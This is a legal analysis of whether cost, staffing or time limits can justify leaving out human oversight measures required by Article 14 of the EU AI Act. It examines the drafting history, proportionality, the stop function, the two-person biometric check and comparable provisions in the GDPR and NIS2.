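# Human oversight under the EU AI Act: can cost or organisational limits justify leaving out a safeguard?

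## What human oversight does the AI Act require, and from whom?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act regulates AI systems according to the danger they pose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, leaves most systems largely alone, and places its most detailed requirements, including human oversight, on the high-risk systems in between. Article 14 requires whoever develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs and step in when it goes wrong. The article lists what those people must be able to do but does not mention money, staff or time, which leaves open whether a company may omit a safeguard on such grounds.

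### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, one of which depends on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including education, credit scoring and employment. The recruitment entry covers tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard sets out, so it includes software that screens CVs. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) summarises an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A tool that only puts CVs into a uniform layout might qualify for this exception, but one that ranks applicants is very unlikely to.

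The other way an AI system can be high-risk is through product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Software that marks suspected tumours on scans is also high-risk if the rules on medical devices require an outside assessment.

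### Provider and deployer

The Act divides oversight between providers and deployers. Article 3 defines both terms, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* prints the definitions alongside the oversight rule. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A software company that sells a CV-screening tool is the provider, and an employer that sorts applications with it is the deployer. A hospital that builds scan-reading software and uses it on its own patients is both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

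Article 14 is addressed to the provider. The deployer has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, approve of this division because the provider can do most for oversight at the technical level and the deployer at the organisational level. However, they find it still unclear how many qualified people a deployer must employ for the task.

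Because these duties are divided, providers and deployers bear different costs. A provider pays once to design a feature and can spread the expense over all its customers, while a deployer pays for its overseers' working hours for as long as it uses the system.

### What Article 14 asks for

Under the basic duty in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including the interface between person and machine, so that natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) can oversee them effectively throughout their use. Oversight is not effective if the person at the screen has no means of noticing or correcting an error.

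Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from the intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as an employer using a tool meant for warehouse jobs to rank candidates for management posts. Oversight matters most where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, for example those on data quality and accuracy, so it does not replace sound design.

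Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ..." of the system. All three yardsticks describe the system and its setting. None describes the finances of the company. The provider can then choose between two types of measure, or combine them:

- The provider builds the measure into the system before sale, "when technically feasible". A CV-screening tool might hold back every rejection until a recruiter has confirmed it.
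- The provider identifies a measure that is appropriate for the deployer to carry out. The instructions might tell the employer to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications each week.

Even with the second type, the deployer depends on the provider. Griesel and Matschak point out that if the provider picks the wrong measures or builds them badly, the deployer can oversee less. In their analysis of the drafts and the provisional agreement on the Act, they also note that the law prescribes no specific tool. Which measure or interface a system needs depends on the individual case and the proportionality of the options. They doubt that such a flexible rule suits systems that are high-risk by definition.

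The preamble adds a little guidance but creates no duties of its own. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, ensure that the system has built-in operational limits it cannot override. They should also guide the overseer on whether, when and how to intervene.

Paragraph 4 turns to the people who do the overseeing. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able, "as appropriate and proportionate" (a qualifier that the Act does not define), to do five things:

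1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available;
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

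The fourth ability means that a recruiter can invite an applicant whom the tool ranked last. For a surgeon using a robotic arm, the fifth concerns how the arm stops, since one that freezes in the middle of a cut may do more harm than one that first withdraws.

Automation bias, the second item, is the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A radiologist may accept a tumour marking that they would have rejected after reading the scan unaided, or may miss a tumour because the software marked nothing. The bias can also undermine the other four abilities. A recruiter who has an override button but never doubts the ranking will not press it, so the employer has paid for a measure that removes hardly any risk. The provision on automation bias concerns only awareness of the tendency, particularly where a system supplies information or recommendations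 for human decisions. Taken alone, it does not oblige anyone to prove that overseers resist the bias.

### When the duties begin to apply

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. Its duties were originally due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, or a year later for those under Annex I. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. Under its Article 1(40), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as the CV-screening tool, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, such as the medical device.

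The delay was partly for economic reasons. Technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and the legislator feared that implementation costs would rise significantly if the duties began on time. The delay did not change the human oversight duty itself. The Omnibus does not amend Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment.

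For some systems, the duty will apply later or not at all. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A CV-screening tool that first reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the Omnibus, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery, and it is left to the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law. The position of medical devices is unchanged, but the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does. For those products, it can limit several of the Act's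 requirements, including human oversight.

There is little practical guidance so far. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard, those who follow it are presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help a company determine whether its system is high-risk, but guidance on the obligations themselves was still to come.

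There is also no enforcement practice or judgment on Article 14. The first cases about the Act to reach the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, concern other matters. A Bulgarian court referred the first in November 2024. Its questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), centre on Article 86, a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and on whether a judge must be able to review automated phone bills. The Court dismissed a second reference between the same parties as manifestly inadmissible in an order of December 2025, recorded in the Court of Justice's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

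The remaining case is more relevant and is still pending, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*. In it, a Bulgarian court asks whether it may rely on an expert's report that software helped to produce, if the expert has checked the results by hand. Its questions refer to a "principle of human oversight" but link it to Article 86. The court also asks whether it may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply. If it may, a ruling on Article 14 could in theory come before the duty applies. For now, anyone asking whether cost can excuse a missing safeguard has to rely on the Act's wording, its drafting history and comparable laws.

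### Proportionality and its two roles

Much of that work depends on proportionality, a general principle of EU law. The Court of Justice gave it a classic formulation in 1990 in *Fedesa*, a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming. The principle has three steps, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical rule requiring every employer to have a second recruiter check each rejection that a CV-screening tool proposes.

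The first step is suitability, which requires that the rule be capable of serving its aim, here fewer wrongful rejections. The rule would fail this step if second recruiters only repeated what the tool and the first recruiter had decided. The second step is necessity, which requires the legislator to choose the least burdensome of the measures that serve the aim equally well. Checking a random sample would be cheaper, but the rule would fail this step only if sampling caught wrongful rejections just as reliably. The third step is balance, which requires that the burden not be excessive in relation to the aim, even if no milder measure works as well. Cost can therefore matter at the second step, in choosing between equally effective measures, and at the third, where it is weighed against the benefit.

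The usual role of proportionality is to limit what the legislator may impose. The legislator judges whether a rule is proportionate, and a court that disagrees can strike it down. For example, the Omnibus adds bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and its preamble calls the bans proportionate partly because providers of general tools need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

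Proportionality's other role begins once a valid rule exists. The legislator has written proportionality into the duty, and the company must apply it to its own system, subject to review by the authorities. The Omnibus also has an example of this in the new Article 17(2). Providers must implement their quality management in proportion to the size of their organisation, but must always keep the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires.

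Article 14 involves both the provider and the deployer. In paragraph 4, the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the provider's duty. Paragraph 5 requires two competent people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. This check does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, but a police force cannot make that decision itself.

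EU legislation must be proportionate, but this does not mean that every company may apply its own proportionality test and drop the measures that fail it. The principle can still influence how one reads an unclear duty. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on the code for general-purpose AI models, uses proportionality in this way, together with *effet utile*, the doctrine that a provision should be read so that it achieves its purpose. For oversight the two may well conflict, because proportionality favours a lighter burden and *effet utile* favours a measure that works.

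### Three reasons for leaving a measure out

Companies may mean different things when they call a measure impossible or unreasonable. They may mean that nobody can build it. For example, a provider may find no reliable method for showing a radiologist why a complex model marked a certain spot on a scan. This limit is technical and applies to every company, however much money it has. Article 14(3) expressly refers to it with the words "when technically feasible", but only for measures that the provider builds into the system.

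A provider or employer may also decide that a measure is too expensive for the risk it would remove. For example, the provider could build a better interface, or the employer could have a second recruiter read every rejected application. Part of the expense is finding out whether a measure works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and trials with real users in varied settings, which take considerable resources.

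Finally, the organisation may lack the people or the time. A small clinic might be able to afford a second reader of scans but find no radiologist to hire, and a public office could have a backlog that leaves only a few minutes for each file. These limits depend on the organisation rather than the system, so the same tool, with the same risks to the people it assesses, may be well supervised in one place and hardly supervised in another.

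In practice these reasons overlap. "Not feasible" often means too expensive, and higher salaries can end some staff shortages. An objection is technical if only a technical advance would remove the obstacle, but it is about cost if a larger budget would, even if the company describes it differently.

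## Must every technically possible oversight measure be implemented?

Article 14 does not oblige a provider to implement every technically possible safeguard. The provider must choose measures that fit the system's risks and that together allow people to oversee it effectively, and it may leave out further measures that this goal does not require. It is less clear whether a provider may also leave out a measure because of its price. Several phrases in the Act soften the oversight duty, but none mentions cost, so the answer depends largely on what each phrase modifies and how it came into the text.

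### What the qualifying phrases modify

The broadest wording is in paragraph 3, which requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It applies to the overall amount of oversight and can increase it as well as reduce it. A CV-screening tool that only suggests a reading order for applications needs less supervision than one that sends out rejections overnight. The European Commission, in a non-binding summary on its website, paraphrases the requirement as measures "proportional to" the same three factors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives similar advice in a checklist on automated decision-making. It recommends oversight proportionate to the risk for individuals and society, with more formal and robust arrangements where the risk to people's rights is high.

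The phrase "context of use" leaves some room for a company to argue that a tight budget counts, because a hospital with one radiologist on duty at night is a different context from a fully staffed department. But that hospital would need stronger measures, because a tired radiologist working alone is more likely to accept a false marking and the measures have to be commensurate with the risk.

The words "when technically feasible" apply only to built-in measures. A provider that cannot build a measure in must therefore still ensure oversight by other means, usually by specifying something for the deployer to do. For example, if no reliable method can explain why software marked a spot on a scan, the instructions could ask the radiologist to read the scan before seeing the marking.

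Paragraph 3 counts against the opposite reading of the phrase, that a provider must build in whatever is feasible. It lets the provider use built-in measures, deployer measures or both, and that choice would mean little if the provider had to build in every feasible measure. Paragraph 2 offers better support for a strict reading. It says oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks, and minimising could mean continuing until nothing more can be done. However, this is only an aim. The Act's express duty to eliminate or reduce risks through design is in Article 9, on risk management, which has its own drafting history.

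The state of the art, meaning the generally acknowledged level of technology and good practice, is a natural measure of feasibility. The Commission's original proposal referred to it in the article on risk management. In January 2022 the French Presidency of the Council, the institution representing member state governments, moved the reference to Article 8. The Council of the European Union (2022) explains in its cover note that the reference concerns all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including human oversight. A provider therefore need not pursue a technique that exists only in a research laboratory.

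Paragraph 4 contains the most flexible phrase, "as appropriate and proportionate". It precedes the list of five things overseers must be able to do, so it applies to all of them. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, assumes in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* that the legislator chose both adjectives deliberately. He takes "proportionate" to mean how intensive a measure is and "appropriate" to mean how well it suits the system and the process. On this reading, a person might check a low-risk system only at fixed intervals, while a highly autonomous one with serious consequences could require constant monitoring.

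Article 14(4) does not specify what the measures must be proportionate to. Its opening words, "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", refer back to paragraph 3, which lists risks, autonomy and context. Paragraph 3 does not list cost, although scholars disagree about whether the general idea of proportionality brings it in.

Recital 73 is worded less strictly than the article. In the text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, "where appropriate" qualifies the built-in limits, the system's responsiveness to its operator, and the overseers' necessary competence, training and authority. Wojdyło infers in In Principle that the legislator did not intend to force the built-in functions on every provider. That is a fair reading of the recital, but a recital cannot set aside an article. For example, Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, without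 the qualifier "where appropriate".

### How "proportionate" entered the text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already required that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but the word "proportionate" did not appear in Article 14. The main versions differ as follows:

| Version | Effective oversight, 14(1) | Yardstick for measures, 14(3) | Qualifier for the five abilities, 14(4) | Two-person check, 14(5) |
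|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Unqualified | None | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | No exception |
| Council, November 2022 | Unqualified | None | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | Exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "as proportionate to the risks" | "take into account" risks, automation and context | Same as Council | No exception |
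| Negotiated draft, January 2024 | Unqualified | "commensurate to" risks, autonomy and context | Same as Council | Same exception as Council |
| Final Act, June 2024 | Unqualified | "commensurate with" risks, autonomy and context | "as appropriate and proportionate" | Same exception as Council |

The Council added "proportionate" to paragraph 4, alongside the existing "appropriate". Its first redraft of the article dates from January 2022, and the word was in the text by that November, when it appeared in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which became the governments' negotiating position. Parliament then used the same qualifier in its amendments, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prints beside the Commission's text. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a law firm's copy of the negotiated text with notes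 on the origin of many passages, attributes the sentence to the Council.

The reasons of the Council of the European Union are only partly on record. According to the cover note to the November text, the Council had adjusted many requirements for high-risk systems to make them "more technically feasible and less burdensome". This helps a company argue that cost should count. But the examples in the note are data quality and the technical documentation of small firms. The purpose given for Article 14 is instead more effective cooperation between providers and users (the drafts' term for deployers).

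The standard in paragraph 3 began with Parliament, which wanted oversight to "take into account" the specific risks, the level of automation and the context. The negotiators changed this to require that measures be "commensurate". Schönherr's copy has no origin note for the passage, which suggests that they wrote it during the talks. The new wording is stricter, since a provider can take a risk into account and still do too little about it.

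The last change deleted "to the circumstances", which was still in the draft of 21 January 2024. A company could have presented its finances as one of the circumstances, so the deletion weakens the case for considering cost. This is only weak evidence, though, because the deletion may have been a correction of language. Between the same two versions, "commensurate to" became "commensurate with", and "one or all" of two types of measure became "one or both", which were both corrections of that kind.

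The European Commission considered cost when it proposed the Act. The explanatory memorandum in its *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021), the German version of the proposal, describes the requirements as the minimum necessary to deal with the risks of AI, without disproportionately raising the cost of bringing AI products to market. A provider can cite this passage to ask for a lenient interpretation, but an authority can also cite it to argue that if the Commission had already weighed the cost and proposed only the minimum, there is little a company can leave out.

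### What a provider can adjust

Providers have considerable freedom over the form of oversight. They can vary how often a person checks the system, how many outputs that person sees, and whether the check comes before or after an output takes effect. Wojdyło's article in *In Principle* compares three models from an expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines for the Commission. A person can take an active part in each decision, monitor the system while it runs, or keep only general control over whether and how the organisation uses it. He finds that the Act requires active participation only in special cases, such as remote biometric identification, and he considers monitoring the safe choice elsewhere.

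This freedom shrinks when nobody can undo an output. Wojdyło's example is software that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. A removed student loses the chance to take the exam, so Wojdyło argues that a person must examine each case before removal. If an output can still be reversed, he considers it permissible to review only selected cases afterwards, such as contested ones, and he recommends periodic tests of other results. An employer using a CV-screening tool can reverse a rejection while the post is vacant, but can hardly do so once it has hired someone else.

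Paragraph 1 appears to fix the result: people must be able to oversee the system effectively, without qualification. EUR-Lex shows that Parliament proposed a qualifier in 2023, under which oversight would have been effective only "as proportionate to the risks associated with those systems". The final text omits it, but this does not prove that the negotiators rejected the idea. They may have thought it superfluous once paragraph 3 had its own standard. Even Parliament's version referred to risks, not expense.

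The structure of the article also supports a fixed minimum. Because paragraph 4 implements paragraph 1, proportionality in paragraph 4 concerns how a provider achieves effective oversight. A provider may choose the cheaper of two equally effective interfaces, but it may not choose an interface that leaves overseers unable to notice errors, however much money this saves.

The Act does not define "effectively", so the minimum level of oversight it requires is uncertain. Suppose a recruiter's sample check catches six in ten wrongful rejections. The provider might call this effective and a rejected applicant might disagree, and the Act contains no figure that would settle the dispute. A company could therefore bring cost in indirectly by setting the threshold according to its budget. Paragraph 2 makes this harder because it ties oversight to preventing or reducing harm.

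Testing methods will also matter, because a product could pass the kind of simple checklist that Langer and colleagues describe by having a stop button, even if no overseer would recognise in time that they should press it. The EDPS also warns that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on its design and on how an organisation implements it.

Deployers have less choice over which measures to use. Wojdyło's In Principle article notes that the Act never expressly requires a deployer to keep a high-risk system under human oversight. He derives this duty from Article 26(1), which requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, because those instructions must describe the oversight measures. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities, but he reads this as flexibility only about how to carry out a measure. If the instructions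 call for a weekly sample of rejected applications, the employer can decide which recruiter reads it and on which day, but it cannot abandon the sample because its recruiters are busy.

### Can a provider leave out the stop function?

A more radical reading of "as appropriate and proportionate" would let a provider drop one of the five abilities altogether. The stop function is a good test of this reading because it seems pointless for some systems and is expensive to build for others.

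The wording gives this interpretation some support. In legislation, "as appropriate" often means "if appropriate", and recital 73 calls for a system to respond to its operator "where appropriate", not in every case. A stop button would also be of little use in some systems, such as software that marks a single scan on request and finishes before the radiologist could press it. Even Wojdyło accepts in *In Principle* that a system might not need an option to refrain from using it if people can easily undo its effects.

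His concession is smaller than it seems, because the Act presents that option as one of several alternatives. An overseer who can reverse an output can still correct the system. The Act is similarly flexible about the stop function, since it allows "a similar procedure" instead of a button. For the scan software, it may be enough to let the radiologist cancel a batch of scans or switch off the marking function, which costs almost nothing. A provider therefore rarely has to drop the ability in order to avoid an absurd result.

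The drafting history also counts against leaving out the stop function. In the amendments on EUR-Lex, Parliament proposed an exception for cases where human interference "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance", judged by the state of the art. The final text omits this exception but includes another part of the same amendment, requiring the system to halt "in a safe state".

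The safe-state requirement addresses the danger of stopping a system. Abruptly cutting off software that balances an electricity network could cause a blackout, so a safe stop might involve handing control to human operators or to a simpler conventional program. But a provider has no exception to cite if its only objection is that a stop function would interrupt the service or slow the product down. The provider could argue that the negotiators removed the exception because "as appropriate and proportionate" already covered it, but Parliament's version contained both, which suggests that Parliament, at least, did not think the phrase was enough.

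Wojdyło reaches a similar conclusion. He warns against using appropriateness to justify omitting any of the measures in Article 14, and he would allow adjustments only if they preserve real human oversight and the ability to halt the system and to prevent or reverse undesirable effects. If a fast, highly automated design conflicts with these aims, he thinks the provider should change the design, even if that makes the system less efficient. He presents this as only one possible interpretation, and it is the opinion of a single practitioner.

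It nevertheless fits the history of the text. The negotiators changed the degree required for some abilities but deleted none of them. For example, the Commission wanted overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, while the Act requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. By the same logic, a provider can keep the stop function simple where little can go wrong. To leave it out, the provider would need a reason that lies in the system, such as having no continuing operation to interrupt, rather than a shortage of money.

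### The two-person rule and its exception

Article 14 specifies a number of overseers in only one case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. If a camera at a stadium matches a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, the operator cannot turn the visitor away because of the match until two people have each confirmed it. The Council added the word "separately", which guards against the second person simply agreeing with the first.

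Recital 73 comes closest to mentioning cost where it says that the check "should not pose unnecessary burden or delays", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The two people may work for the same organisation or for different ones, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. It can be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. These concessions reduce the burden of the check but still require two people. The second person's working time is a necessary burden, because without it there would be no second verification.

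In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the requirement does not apply where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The Council of the European Union added this exception, which neither the Commission nor Parliament had proposed. The Council's cover note describes a general wish to give police appropriate flexibility in using high-risk systems. A national statute might, for example, allow police to act on one officer's confirmation while searching for an abducted child. A stadium operator could not rely on that statute, even if its staff were just as short of time.

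Lawyers can draw opposite inferences from this exception. On a narrow reading, a duty can be relaxed only where the Act says so. The legislator limited the exception to four public fields, required a basis in law and left everyone else bound by the rule. If every deployer could drop a measure it found disproportionate, police forces could too, and the exception would be unnecessary. The Act also gives small firms specific relief from specific duties, which is consistent with this reading.

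The exception illustrates the principle of proportionality, which applies throughout EU law. By including it, the legislator acknowledged that even a safeguard against false matches can be too burdensome. An express exception was necessary only because "at least two" is a rigid number. Paragraphs 3 and 4 need no such exception, since "commensurate" and "proportionate" already allow the duty to vary.

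The point about rigidity is sound, so the lack of an exception in paragraphs 3 and 4 does not prove that cost is irrelevant to them. But it does not make cost relevant either, because the measures can vary with risk, autonomy and context without reference to money. The exception to the two-person check also leaves the judgement to legislators, who can weigh officers' time and operational delays against the danger of wrongful arrests for a whole field of public activity, and not to the organisation that would save the money. For the two-person check, the narrow view is hard to avoid, so a stadium operator that cannot afford a second verifier must not act on the matches.

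## Does cost count when oversight measures are chosen?

Cost may help a provider choose between oversight measures that would each work well enough, but nothing in Article 14 clearly allows weaker oversight because it is cheaper. Lawyers could treat cost as an ordinary factor to weigh against risk, as irrelevant, or as a tie-breaker between equally effective measures. The tie-breaker view fits the text best, although it needs refining because two measures are rarely equally effective. Scholars of Article 14 mostly ask whether human oversight works, and few discuss its cost.

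### How scholars approach proportionality

Griesel and Matschak, who worked from the provisional agreement of early 2024, observe that the text does not explain "appropriate", "proportionate", "context" or "circumstances". They suggest that an assessment of proportionality should consider the system's risks, context and level of automation. They do not discuss whether a provider must adopt every technically conceivable measure, and they do not mention money or time. Their version of paragraph 4 still contained the words "to the circumstances", but they do not cite those words as a reason to consider a company's finances.

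According to one sentence in the passage, the proportionality test will primarily have to evaluate "the advantages and disadvantages of the AI application". This comes closer to economics, since a company might count saved wages among the advantages. However, the sentence is about the application as a whole, not the price of a single oversight measure. The passage's example also concerns harm to people. Under a proposed EU directive on platform work, companies would assess whether automated management exposes workers to accidents, mental strain or ergonomic risks.

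Griesel and Matschak also argue that the high-risk classification already limits the choice of oversight measures. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so they expect the demands on oversight to be high in general, even though the details depend on the case. They make the same point about the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, a policy document that preceded the Act. It let the type and intensity of oversight vary with a system's use and effects, but all its examples were demanding, such as requiring a person to validate an output before it takes effect, or to monitor the system and be able to switch it off in real time. On this view, a provider cannot question whether oversight is worth paying for at all.

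Griesel and Matschak expect oversight requirements to rise with the level of automation, and they think a draft international standard could help to measure that level. Its scale runs from no automation to a system that can change its own goals or field of use without outside control. Customers often buy a more autonomous system because it saves staff, but under this criterion its autonomy also increases the oversight it needs. In their introduction, Griesel and Matschak find it unclear how applications built for economic efficiency can meet such intensive requirements, but they do not suggest that efficiency should lower them.

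A company might instead try to save on oversight by doing more elsewhere, such as testing the system extensively before sale. The expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines accepted that intensive testing could make up for weaker human oversight. Griesel and Matschak find the Act unclear on this point, but they expect any leeway to be small because these requirements apply only to high-risk systems.

Other scholars have focused on what makes oversight effective. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The university's summary attributes no view on cost to her, but it reports a concern from a podcast that some civil servants are formally responsible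 for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them. If effective oversight requires time, an office that halves the minutes spent on each file makes the safeguard cheaper but also weaker.

Fink also warns against using human oversight as an excuse to reduce other safeguards. This warning, together with Griesel and Matschak's doubts about testing, suggests that a company can rarely save money by substituting oversight for the Act's other requirements, or the reverse.

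Sven Hetmank and Philip Meinel, two scholars in Dresden, published a German article on Article 14 in November 2024. They examine whether Article 14 gives clear instructions for putting oversight into practice and what challenges this creates for providers and deployers, according to a short notice from TU Dresden, *Neue Veröffentlichung: Menschliche Aufsicht in der KI-VO* (2024), which records no position on cost. Meinel also worked with computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists on a general account of effective oversight, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024). Its conditions include causal power, meaning the overseer can change what happens, and epistemic access, meaning the overseer knows enough about the system and the situation. Sterz and colleagues find that the abilities in Article 14(4) reflect their conditions.

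Neither condition depends on why a company fails to meet it. A recruiter who sees only a ranking and not the applications behind it lacks epistemic access, whether the provider forgot to display them or left them out to save money on the interface.

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, analysed the Commission's proposal and warned of the consequences of trusting providers too much to secure the infrastructure for oversight. The warning is general, but it matters for cost because a provider that declares a measure too expensive saves money by leaving it out.

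The German-language writers whom Griesel and Matschak cite also argue from safety or from the vagueness of the text. For example, Griesel and Matschak cite Ulrich Gassner's work on medical devices for the danger that switching off a system monitoring vital signs during an operation could kill the patient. That danger is a reason to design the stop function differently, even if the safer design cost more.

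### Is cost an ordinary factor?

The best argument for counting cost rests on the word "proportionate". In EU law, proportionality normally means weighing a burden against an aim, and money is an obvious burden. Under Recital 64 of the Act, the measures providers adopt to comply should also be proportionate as well as effective. A provider could therefore argue that Article 14 did not need to mention cost separately.

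Fabian Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets "appropriate" measures throughout the Act and uses Article 14(3) as one of his examples. He derives two requirements from recital 64: a measure must actually reduce the risk, and the reduction must justify the burden. He proposes that providers should have to adopt a measure unless its expense or other burden would be "grossly disproportionate" to the amount of risk it removes. A provider would have to make a slight software change that prevents a serious failure, but might not have to incur an enormous expense, or fundamentally alter what the system is useful for, to address a very marginal risk.

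This gives cost less influence than an ordinary factor would have. If cost and benefit counted equally, a provider could leave out a measure that cost only slightly more than it was worth, but Teichmann's test would still require the measure.

The legal basis for the test is weak, at least for human oversight. The words "grossly disproportionate" appear in neither Article 14 nor recital 64. Teichmann takes them from the safety engineering principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", and the article he cites for it is about tolerable levels of investment risk. He suggests that a system for triaging emergency patients may need real-time intervention or several human checks, while periodic audits and an override option might be enough for a CV-screening tool. The oversight in these examples differs because of the systems' autonomy and impact, which Article 14(3) already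 covers, and not because of cost.

Teichmann also thinks nobody should deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce its remaining risk to an acceptable level. On this view, excessive cost could excuse leaving out an extra measure, but it would not make an unacceptably risky system lawful.

Treating cost as an ordinary factor is also a problem because the company pays for oversight while other people bear much of the harm. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes the same problem for training data. Collecting new data and retraining a model may be desirable for society but cost the company more than it would gain.

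Suppose an extra check on a CV-screening tool costs an employer €30,000 a year and prevents 20 wrongful rejections. The employer might value each missed candidate at €500 and conclude that the check is worth only €10,000. If each rejected applicant loses €5,000 in earnings, the check prevents another €100,000 of harm that does not appear in the employer's accounts. Oversight under Article 14(2) is meant to address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so any argument from cost would at least have to include the applicants' losses. Some of these, such as discrimination, are hard to express in euros.

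A more basic obstacle is that paragraph 1 requires effective oversight without qualification. If cost were an ordinary factor, a high enough cost could in theory outweigh effectiveness. In *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity*, Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022) called the effective oversight required by paragraphs 1 and 2 in the Commission's proposal a "rather strong and non-negotiable position". They were not discussing cost, but the final Act keeps the wording of paragraph 1 that they relied on.

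### Laws that name the cost of implementation

Other EU laws do mention cost when they require organisations to choose appropriate safeguards. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does so in Articles 25 (data protection by design) and 32 (security). The NIS2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for organisations such as energy suppliers and hospitals, does so in Article 21. The AI Act itself also mentions cost in Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial in a way that machines can detect.

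| Provision | Duty | Factors in the text | Cost named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 24(1) | General measures to comply with the GDPR | Nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing; risks to people | No |
| GDPR, Article 25(1) | Data protection by design | As in Article 24, plus the state of the art and the cost of implementation | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 32(1) | Security of personal data | As in Article 25 | Yes |
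| NIS2 Directive, Article 21(1) | Cybersecurity | State of the art, relevant standards and cost of implementation; also exposure to risk, the organisation's size, and the likelihood and severity of incidents | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Marking of AI-generated content | Technical feasibility, type of content, costs of implementation and state of the art | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14(3) | Human oversight | Risks, level of autonomy and context of use | No |

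The NIS2 Directive offers the closest comparison because it requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, the same adjectives as in Article 14(4) of the AI Act. It also mentions the cost of implementation, which would have been unnecessary if the two adjectives already covered cost. The directive also requires authorities and organisations to consider an organisation's size when they assess proportionality. A company could cite this as evidence that proportionality in EU law can depend on who has to comply. An authority could answer that the legislator included size in the directive but not in Article 14.

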